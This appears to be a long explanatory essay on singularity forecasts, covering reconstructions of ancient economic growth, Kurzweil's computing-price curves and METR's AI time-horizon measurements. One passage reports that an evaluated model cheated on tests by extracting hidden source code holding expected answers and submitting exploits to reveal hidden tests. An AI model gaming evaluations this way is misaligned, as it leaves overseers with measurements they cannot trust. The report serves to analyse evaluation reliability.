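Roodman and Hanson both need rough estimates of how fast the world economy grew before 1500, because nobody measured it at the time. Roodman multiplied estimated population by estimated income per person. For 10,000 BCE he used four million people and an income of 400 dollars each, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison also supplied incomes for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For the years in between, Roodman assumed that income had risen and fallen with population.

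Income per person hardly changes in Roodman's series before 1500, so nearly all the early growth in output is growth in estimated population. The assumed incomes can also move in the wrong direction. Historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death because the survivors had more land each, but Roodman notes that average world income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

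The population figures come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from one another by more than 30 percent, but Roodman warns that scholars copied and adjusted earlier figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. He takes his margins of error from a historical database built for climate research, which gives 100 percent either way for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700. Shifting all the figures up or down together by these margins only moves the median date between 2043 and 2050. But an error in a single key year might change the order of slow and fast periods, which a uniform shift leaves largely intact.

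In Roodman's data, world population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500, so the average growth rate was higher after the year 1 than before it. If the true figure for the year 1 was about 238 million, which is well inside the 75 percent margin, the average growth rate was the same in both periods.

### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the first farmers until the twentieth century. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older atlas. Roodman's figures for those years come from the same atlas, so they are speculative too.

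Garfinkel then asked how much of the hyperbolic pattern remains without the industrial upturn. He fitted the population estimates up to 1700 with an equation in which the growth rate could rise with population, fall with it or stay constant. His confidence interval for r runs from about 0.8 to 1.5. That range includes both exponential growth, where r is 1, and exponents almost as high as Roodman's, so the early estimates aren't enough to distinguish the two. Garfinkel added that they are too unreliable to support a strong conclusion either way.

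He also looked at archaeological evidence, including studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period as a rough guide to population. He thought the better data sets were weak evidence against smooth hyperbolic growth, because they show bursts of growth in particular regions, which the studies often link to the start of intensive farming. But he gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data are useless for settling this question.

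Garfinkel thinks a single large transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a trend thousands of years old. Farming societies got their energy from plants and muscles, moved goods no faster than wind and animals allowed, and did almost no organised research. Industrial societies differ in all these ways at once. He also doubts that invention drove most growth before the Industrial Revolution, since farmers could produce more just by clearing land or adopting crops from elsewhere. If he is right, the acceleration was real, but it gives much less reason to expect another.

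The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying under the post, accepted that the figures between the years 1 and 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He still preferred a continuous model because growth has clearly sped up since 1500, where the data are better, and three separate exponentials fit that period badly despite having more adjustable parameters. He also doubted that energy, transport, education and research would all have changed together. If they changed at different times, growth would look continuous. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, and that crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, had boosted population after 1500 in a way that might never recur.

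Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is exactly proportional to size, which means B = 1, or r = 2. A singularity requires only that B exceed 0. Rejecting r = 2 would show that Kremer's estimate was wrong, but r = 1.55 also produces a singularity. Roodman is right about the mathematics, and his point weakens any argument aimed only at strict proportionality. For example, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reads roughly that proportional pattern from DeLong's data, yet Roodman's equation gives an r of only about 1.52 when he fits it to the same series. But Garfinkel's regression up to 1700 left the exponent free and still couldn't exclude exponential growth.

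Roodman also asked for an explicit statistical model of the alternative, because without one nobody can say how much better or worse it fits. His own test had compared hyperbolic growth with a constant average rate, not with one or two sudden changes. He conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that the episodes may all be in the past. But he didn't think an episodic history made explosive growth less likely, since Hanson's model has episodes and still leads to doublings within weeks.

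Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, had relied on the idea of accelerating growth in a series of essays about why this century might be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth and said he was far from confident. That seems about right for the record as a whole, although the acceleration between about 1500 and the mid-twentieth century is well established. The figures before 1500 are too weak to show whether growth was accelerating, and growth has not accelerated in the last few decades.

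### The same past and different centuries ahead

A conventional forecast puts world growth at 2.5 percent a year or less, based on slowing population growth and steady growth of income per person in rich countries. At 2.5 percent, output would double between 2019 and 2047 and reach about 540 trillion dollars by 2100. Roodman's hyperbola passes 500 trillion dollars in 2037, ten years before it becomes infinite. In Hanson's model, growth continues at an industrial pace until some unknown date, after which the economy might double several times in a couple of months. Garfinkel's account of a single transition gives no particular reason to expect a second one, and is compatible with growth that stays level or declines.

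Archaeology could help decide between these accounts. Reliable population estimates for a few dates, especially around the year 1, would show whether growth was already speeding up long before industrialization. Separate figures for the Americas and Africa before regular contact with Europe would be even more useful, because they would allow independent tests of the same equation. Roodman considered such tests but found the regional series too short and uncertain.

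World output in the coming years is a more direct test of the hyperbola. Without shocks, Roodman's equation predicts that output will be about 80 percent higher in 2026 than in 2019. Growth of 3 percent a year would raise output by 23 percent over the same period, and actual growth has been much closer to that. Each further decade of steady growth will push the fitted explosion later and probably lower the estimate of B. A lasting rise to 6 or 7 percent a year would be strong evidence for the hyperbola.

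The same figures are a poor test of Hanson's model, because a new mode would hardly affect the world total until it was large. In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Once it made up a tenth of the world economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. When it was a thousandth of the economy, it would add about a twentieth of a point, far too little to notice in estimates of world output. Early evidence of a new mode would have to come from the fast-growing activity itself.

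## Computing power and Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Computing is the kind of activity Christiano had in mind, starting small and growing far faster than the economy around it. Its price history is also much better documented than the population of the ancient world. Kurzweil used that history to forecast a singularity in 2045, when he expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence many millions of times. He also claimed that computing grows superexponentially, meaning that its growth rate keeps rising.

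### A chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools helps make the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design faster ones. As computing gets cheaper, people also spend more on improving it. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. Another method then takes over, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift. He argues that computing power keeps growing exponentially across these shifts, and that its growth rate also rises exponentially.

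Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points bend upward even on a logarithmic axis. He gives doubling times of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year around 2000.

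Moore's law covers only the last of the five technologies. Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and be followed by three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

A technology's S-curve doesn't show whether or when a successor will arrive. Suppose each technology improves performance a thousandfold and gives way to the next after twenty years. Performance then doubles every two years on average. If each successor takes thirty years to arrive, the doubling time is three years. The growth rate keeps rising only if later technologies bring larger gains or arrive sooner. Kurzweil counted four transitions between computing technologies, which gives some reason to expect another but little reason to expect it on schedule.

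Kurzweil anticipated the objection that growth stops when resources run out, as when rabbits in a new habitat run out of grass. He replied that an evolutionary process draws on its own earlier results and on the variety around it, which do not run out in the same way. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit, but thought it would not constrain growth for a century or more.

### Doubly exponential growth

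*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, models computing power as proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. In the model, new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power, so dW/dt is proportional to W, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

To make the growth rate rise, Kurzweil adds an assumption that spending on computing also grows exponentially:

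dW/dt = ce^(at)W

Here c and a are constants, and the growth rate ce^(at) rises with spending. But in this version the acceleration comes from the growth in spending, which is outside the loop. If spending levels off, W goes back to growing at a constant rate.

The appendix also has a version that needs no outside push, dW/dt = W + W ln W. The logarithm stands for a network effect: each user gains a little when a network grows, but doubling its size doesn't double its value to each of them. The part that matters for the shape of the curve is

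dA/dt = kA log A

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k log A, which rises with the number of digits in A. The growth rate of A is also the speed at which log A increases. Log A therefore grows exponentially, and A itself is an exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt))

If A takes ten years to go from 10 to 100, it reaches 10,000 after twenty years, 100 million after thirty and 10¹⁶ after forty. It squares itself every ten years and is never infinite. (The solution printed in the appendix, exp(eᵗ), belongs to the equation without the first W. With that term the solution is exp(Ceᵗ − 1), where C depends on the starting value, and this is also doubly exponential.)

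Kurzweil knew that a slightly different assumption, dW/dt = W², would give a singularity. Bob Metcalfe had proposed that a network's value rises with the square of its size, but Kurzweil thought this was overstated. He also found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and thought the data matched a double exponential.

The argument from finite resources is weaker than it looks, because a double exponential also outgrows any fixed stock of matter, though it takes longer. A good fit couldn't settle the question either. Ord shows that raising the logarithm in A log A to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. No price data could distinguish an exponent of 1 from one of 1.01.

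### Doubling times since 1939

The double exponential makes a prediction that anyone can check, which is that doubling times keep getting shorter. Kurzweil fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines, with S as the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The growth rate of S doubles every 57 years. This gives S an implied doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 1.2 years in 2000 and under 11 months in 2025.

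Kurzweil's later figures don't show a rising growth rate. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out. The formula implies about 220,000 times for 2005 to 2023. The newer chart starts in 1939, and he now describes it as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic axis, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. In a Science Friday interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called the line "absolutely straight". He no longer describes the data as showing the rising growth rate that was central to the 2001 essay.

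The economist William Nordhaus assembled an independent record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), comparing 253 devices with a person working by hand. He assigned one unit of computing power to a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. He measured early machines by how long they took to add. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, for example, a clerk with an adding machine finished in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. For modern computers, Nordhaus used suites of demanding tasks. Depending on the standard, performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual computing.

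Nearly all of that gain came after a sharp break around the Second World War. In an earlier version of the study, Nordhaus (2001) put the improvement over the preceding century at perhaps tenfold, or about 2 percent a year. From 1940 to 2001 the average was 55 percent a year. At about the time of the break, he switched from measuring how long an addition took to using other measures. That change could explain a single jump in the level, but not sixty years of faster growth.

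Kurzweil's first chart may therefore show two straight lines that meet at an angle instead of a smooth upward curve. The two shapes look much alike when only 49 scattered points mark them. In Nordhaus's figures, the growth rate rose once, when computers became electronic.

The most recent figures, from the research organisation Epoch AI, cover the chips that run AI systems. The performance an average dollar bought rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. The table compares this with the older estimates. The rows for Kurzweil's 2024 data are calculated from the gains he reports.

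| Source | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 essay | 1910–1950 | 36 |
| | 1950–1966 | 24 |
| | around 2000 | 12 |
| Kurzweil, 2024 data | 1939–1959 | 18 |
| | 1959–2005 | 20 |
| | 2005–2023 | 16 |
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | 19 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 20 |

Three years is a short period, and Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the doubling time runs from 17 to 28 months. Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, a doubling every 21 months. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower.

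Other measures show slower growth. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* cites a study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which the number of floating-point operations (the arithmetic used in scientific work) per dollar took 7.7 years to rise tenfold, a doubling time of 28 months. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) allows for new types of chip and for cloud computing, and finds that the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

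Moore's law in its narrow sense has slowed too. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Nvidia's A100 had 54 billion in 2020, a doubling every two years. Nvidia's Blackwell chips of 2024 consist of two joined pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each, so the count per piece has taken more than four years to double since the A100. AI chips have improved faster than this, and Epoch AI credits some of the gain to special circuits for matrix arithmetic and more compact number formats. As Kurzweil expected, other advances have taken over part of the role of shrinking transistors, but they have been design changes like these rather than nanotubes.

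The data show that doubling times shortened sharply around the 1940s and have since stayed between about one and a half and two and a half years, with some signs of lengthening lately. Growth over those eighty years has therefore been exponential but not superexponential.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Even steady exponential growth in chip density took increasing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the chip industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, keeping density doubling every two years took about 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s.

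There were about 21 doublings in that time, so each required roughly 14 percent more researchers than the one before. If twice as many researchers do twice as much, this corresponds to a growth exponent r of about 0.8 for a research force of fixed size. Chips would still have improved if the industry had never hired more researchers, but each doubling would have taken longer than the last. The chart shows exponential growth because the research force grew by about 7 percent a year as the research got harder.

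This is a problem for Kurzweil's explanation of the double exponential. He reasoned that using better tools to build still better ones produces exponential growth by itself, and that exponentially growing resources make growth faster than exponential. The chip industry's resources did grow exponentially, but chip density still grew only exponentially. The extra resources kept the growth rate from falling. Better design software doesn't account for the difference, because researchers in 2014 had it and still achieved far less per person than researchers in 1971.

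It also means that the straight line alone is not enough reason to expect the trend to continue. Another 18-fold increase over the next four decades would take a very large number of engineers, and after that the industry would need 18 times as many again. The trend could slow while chips were still far from any physical limit, simply because firms stopped hiring. It could continue, or speed up, if faster chips supplied the research labour, as in the loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985.

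### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil believed the acceleration began long before computing. In the 2001 essay, he points out that the first cells took billions of years to evolve, while the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appeared, took only tens of millions. *Homo sapiens* emerged within hundreds of thousands of years. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by the year 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two. The World Wide Web took less than a decade. He concludes from this sequence that the pace of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

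Kurzweil's arithmetic is roughly right. A rate of progress that doubles every decade adds up to between 15,000 and 20,000 years' worth of progress over a century, depending on whether it rises smoothly or in steps. The problem is the unit, because although computing power has a definition, nobody can measure how many "years of progress" the Web represents or compare it with the evolution of the thumb.

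In the 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted the sequence on a chart with two logarithmic axes. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line, with the intervals getting shorter towards the present.

The forecaster Theodore Modis had collected many of the milestones himself and objected to Kurzweil's interpretation of them. Choosing milestones requires judgment, and people know far more about recent events than ancient ones. Modis also found that an S-curve fits the same milestones, which would mean that future ones should come further apart.

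Overrepresenting recent events can be enough to produce a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Suppose a historian lists one great event each from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The intervals between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on those axes. The list would look the same if great events had happened once a decade all along and the historian had forgotten most of the older ones. Part of the pattern is also unavoidable, since an event from ten years ago can't have been followed by a gap of more than ten years.

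To answer the charge that he had chosen events arbitrarily to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The points scatter around the same line. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't deal with the crowding of events near the present, because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from modern times. The order of the early events does suggest some real acceleration, since complex animals and then tool-users appeared late in the history of life. But the chart can't show how much of the slope is due to acceleration and how much to recent events being better remembered, and it is no basis for predicting a date.

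### The dated predictions

Kurzweil deserves credit for making many dated forecasts, which can be checked against what happened. He reviewed his own 147 predictions for 2009 from one of his books and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade predictions from the same book. They judged about half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong, and more than half of the predictions for 2019 false.

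Hardware forecasts bear most directly on the law. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, and 200 calculations per second per connection). He expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. The fastest machine of 2010 reached about an eighth of that speed, and no machine exceeded it until 2013.

He also expected 1,000 dollars to buy the capacity of a brain around 2023. By 2005 he had lowered his estimate of that capacity to 10¹⁶ calculations per second but kept the date. In the Science Friday interview he gave the latest figure on his chart as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for 1,000 dollars. The blog post *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that, on Kurzweil's own data, computing power per dollar fell two orders of magnitude short of the forecast.

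The gap remains even for AI chips, which are built to do neural-network calculations. The 2001 essay assumed that these calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and a factor of 100 would close the gap, but AI chip prices do not reflect such a saving. By Epoch AI's figures, 1,000 dollars bought an average of about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on eight-bit numbers at the end of 2025, which is still more than 50 times too few.

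His best-known forecast has held up much better. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a written conversation that judges can't tell from one with a human. He recalls that experts at a Stanford conference expected this to take a hundred years on average. He reports that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had also moved to 2029.

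Kurzweil attributes this success to his graph, but by then the graph had fallen far behind the formula. He told Science Friday that he had expected human-level performance to need about a trillion calculations per second, which is 20,000 times less than the figure in his essay and may have been a slip. Cheaper chips also contributed less to AI's progress than higher spending or better algorithms did. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, while over the last decade investment in hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Kurzweil may be right about 2029 largely because companies greatly increased their spending.

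The difference between his two curves matters more for later dates. With the double exponential, 1,000 dollars would buy the computing capacity of the human race, 10²⁶ calculations per second, around 2049. If the doubling time stays at the sixteen months of his 2024 book, that would happen around 2076, or around 2090 with Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years.

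## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

The price of computing is a poor guide to what AI systems can do, so many forecasters use a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The chart plots the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a person. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off. The curve starts nearly flat and then rises sharply on an ordinary axis, but on a logarithmic axis it is roughly a straight line that became steeper around 2024.

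### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Task length has no upper limit, so it can show whether growth is exponential better than ordinary test scores can, since those eventually flatten as they approach 100 percent.

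The first step is to time people with the relevant skills. The original tasks came from three collections: 66 short software tasks, some research problems that take an expert about eight hours, and a mixed set of problems in cybersecurity, machine learning and programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the range of the whole suite as one second to 16 hours. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

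METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.9, the curve gives a 78% chance of success on a 15-minute task and 22% on a four-hour task. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and this model's 80% horizon would be about 13 minutes.

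A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model itself may need more or less time. The horizon also describes only the kinds of task in the suite, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do half of all the tasks that take people an hour.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The table combines METR's estimates from that month with later ones from its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

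| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

That is about eight doublings in three years. The individual values are less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new suite, most results stayed within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2.3 hours to 3.6, although the model had not changed. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

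The growth rate depends on where the trend starts. METR originally estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models since 2019. On the new suite, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Extending each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives very different forecasts.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 18 hours | 61 hours |
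| 131 days | 37 hours | 254 hours |
| 89 days | 92 hours | 1,570 hours |

After two years, the task length would be about a week and a half of work on the slowest of the three trends and most of a working year on the fastest. All three are plain exponentials fitted to overlapping parts of one data set.

So far the slow trend has been the least accurate. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that interval, the three trends predict that the horizon would reach 7 to 10 hours, but METR measured about 12 for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview they predict 8 to 14 hours,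 and METR measured at least 16.

### The top of the task suite

The estimate for Mythos Preview is qualified with "at least" because the suite has almost no tasks long enough to find the model's limit. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, that length lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying of this estimate, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

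The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the 1.1 suite and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and METR now treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

Cheating by the models has made the estimates even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR concluded that the horizon depended heavily on how it treated such runs, and it did not consider its figures robust.

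A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model completes half of its attempts at eight-hour tasks without cheating and cheats successfully on another fifth. If evaluators count cheating as failure, the model's 50% horizon is eight hours. Its success rate at eight hours rises to 62.5 percent if they exclude the cheating attempts and to 70 percent if they accept them. Suppose also that the model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and that each change in scoring shifts the odds of success by the same factor at every task length. The 50% horizon is then about 14 hours with the cheating attempts excluded and 21 hours with them accepted. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between 8 and 21 hours is nearly six months of progress.

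METR has since relied more on other kinds of test. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes a new version of the time-horizon chart. The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

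### The exponential and the change of 2024

METR's original chart fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.98. This close fit is less impressive because the slope did not stay the same afterwards. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He thought progress was faster than before, though much slower than some people had expected from the growth in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

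Such training may have raised the growth rate only for a while. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would use a large share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. Measurements up to early 2026 show no such slowdown in the 50% horizon, but a commenter on the post noted that the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

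### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, assumed that the doubling time for task length would keep shrinking. One reason to expect this eventually is that a system able to do any task a skilled person can, however long the task, would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth with a fixed doubling time never reaches.

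In the simplest such curve, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the last. If the fraction is 10 percent and the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. This is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent r of about 1.15. The 40 months are the same whether the starting horizon is one minute or one day. A forecaster who assumes this shape therefore sets the date of the singularity almost entirely by choosing the first doubling time and the fraction.

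tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. A commenter replied that the superexponential curve implied an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, and did not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon could appear that year. No such model appeared in 2025, but Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026. The curve's forecast was therefore off by months, and the later result weakened the commenter's case for scepticism.

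The gap has widened since. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam notes that the original curve put task lengths at several months by then and more than a year by the end of 2027. He compares this with a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd's figure is close to the middle row of the extrapolation above, but it comes from converting another index into task lengths, so it isn't an independent check on the trend. The AI Futures Project has revised its own forecasts since the scenario came out.

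A milder superexponential trend is much harder to rule out, because task length doubles only slightly more than twice between GPT-5 and the 16-hour ceiling. With r at 1.15, the doubling time would shrink by only about a fifth over that range, far less than the measurements could detect.

### The S-curve with a midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, instead fitted an S-curve to METR's data on the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). METR had placed the midpoint of any S-curve far in the future. The paper's fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow.

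Ge and colleagues' S-curve has a mean squared error of 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, as in METR's data, the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. But the S-curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues tested both on the same points they had used for fitting. They also fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, misjudging GPT-5 by 15 percent is a 20-minute error, which counts about 25 times as much as the four-minute error from misjudging GPT-4 by a factor of two. The comparison therefore mostly shows which curve passes closer to the last few models.

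Ge and colleagues also tried an exponential version of a more flexible model, which contains METR's curve as a limiting case, and its error was 2,874.67. A more flexible curve can't fit worse than its special case if both are fitted to the same target. But they fitted the flexible model to a different target, successes and failures on individual tasks. The errors in their table therefore reflect the fitting method as well as the shape of growth, which is a further reason for caution.

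An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The longest time horizons on the old suite were about an hour and a half in April 2025 and 2.3 hours in August, and a midpoint between them implies a ceiling of just under four hours. The lower end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is 5.3 hours, so the model had already exceeded this simple S-curve's ceiling when the paper appeared in February 2026.

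Their main model has lasted longer. It treats the horizon as the product of an AI system's basic ability and its reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI's o1 introduced in 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve, with a fitted midpoint of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. As in Kurzweil's chain of technologies, growth can look exponential as long as new S-curves keep arriving, but it stops without them. Ge and colleagues conclude that further growth needs another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

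Ge and colleagues' projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. The November finding that some abilities are still growing exponentially counts against it, though four months are too few to settle the matter. METR's shortening doubling times are also difficult to explain with the model. In the simplified case for which they prove their result, with evenly spaced S-curves, the percentage growth rate falls each time another component levels off, so doubling times should have lengthened. Ge and colleagues say they offer the model as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as a firm forecast, and it is useful as an alternative because it identifies what would have to keep happening for exponential growth to continue.

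### How a horizon can become infinite

The argument that a fully capable system must have an infinite time horizon also applies to much less capable systems. Ord points out that a horizon can go to infinity simply because reliability on a narrow set of tasks reaches 100 percent. If a model never fails at any task in the set, whatever its length, there is no length at which its success rate falls to half. The singularity is then an artefact of the measurement, and the model may still be unable to do anything outside the set.

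In the simplest model of failure, a system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate, and its 50% horizon is 0.693/λ. If engineers cut the failure rate by 0.02 an hour each year, from 0.10 to zero, the horizon goes from 6.9 hours to 8.7, 11.6, 17.3 and 34.7, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. The failure rate falls steadily, but the horizon follows a hyperbola with r = 2, the same exponent as the doomsday curve for world population.

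The same model predicts that a system's 50% horizon is always 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, which is 0.223/λ. A system with a 50% horizon of five hours would have an 80% horizon of 97 minutes and about a 13 percent chance of failing in each hour.

Real models don't behave this way. On the old suite, the ratio was 4.6 for o3, 5.5 for GPT-5 and about 11 for Claude Opus 4.5. With a ratio of 11, the system with the five-hour horizon would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. Such a model fails a fair number of short tasks and completes a fair number of very long ones, so the kind of task must matter a good deal as well as the length. Some of the rise may also be noise in the 50% values, which METR staff suspected too, according to a commenter under the LessWrong post. The ratio for Mythos Preview is known only to be at least 4, because its 50% horizon is a lower bound.

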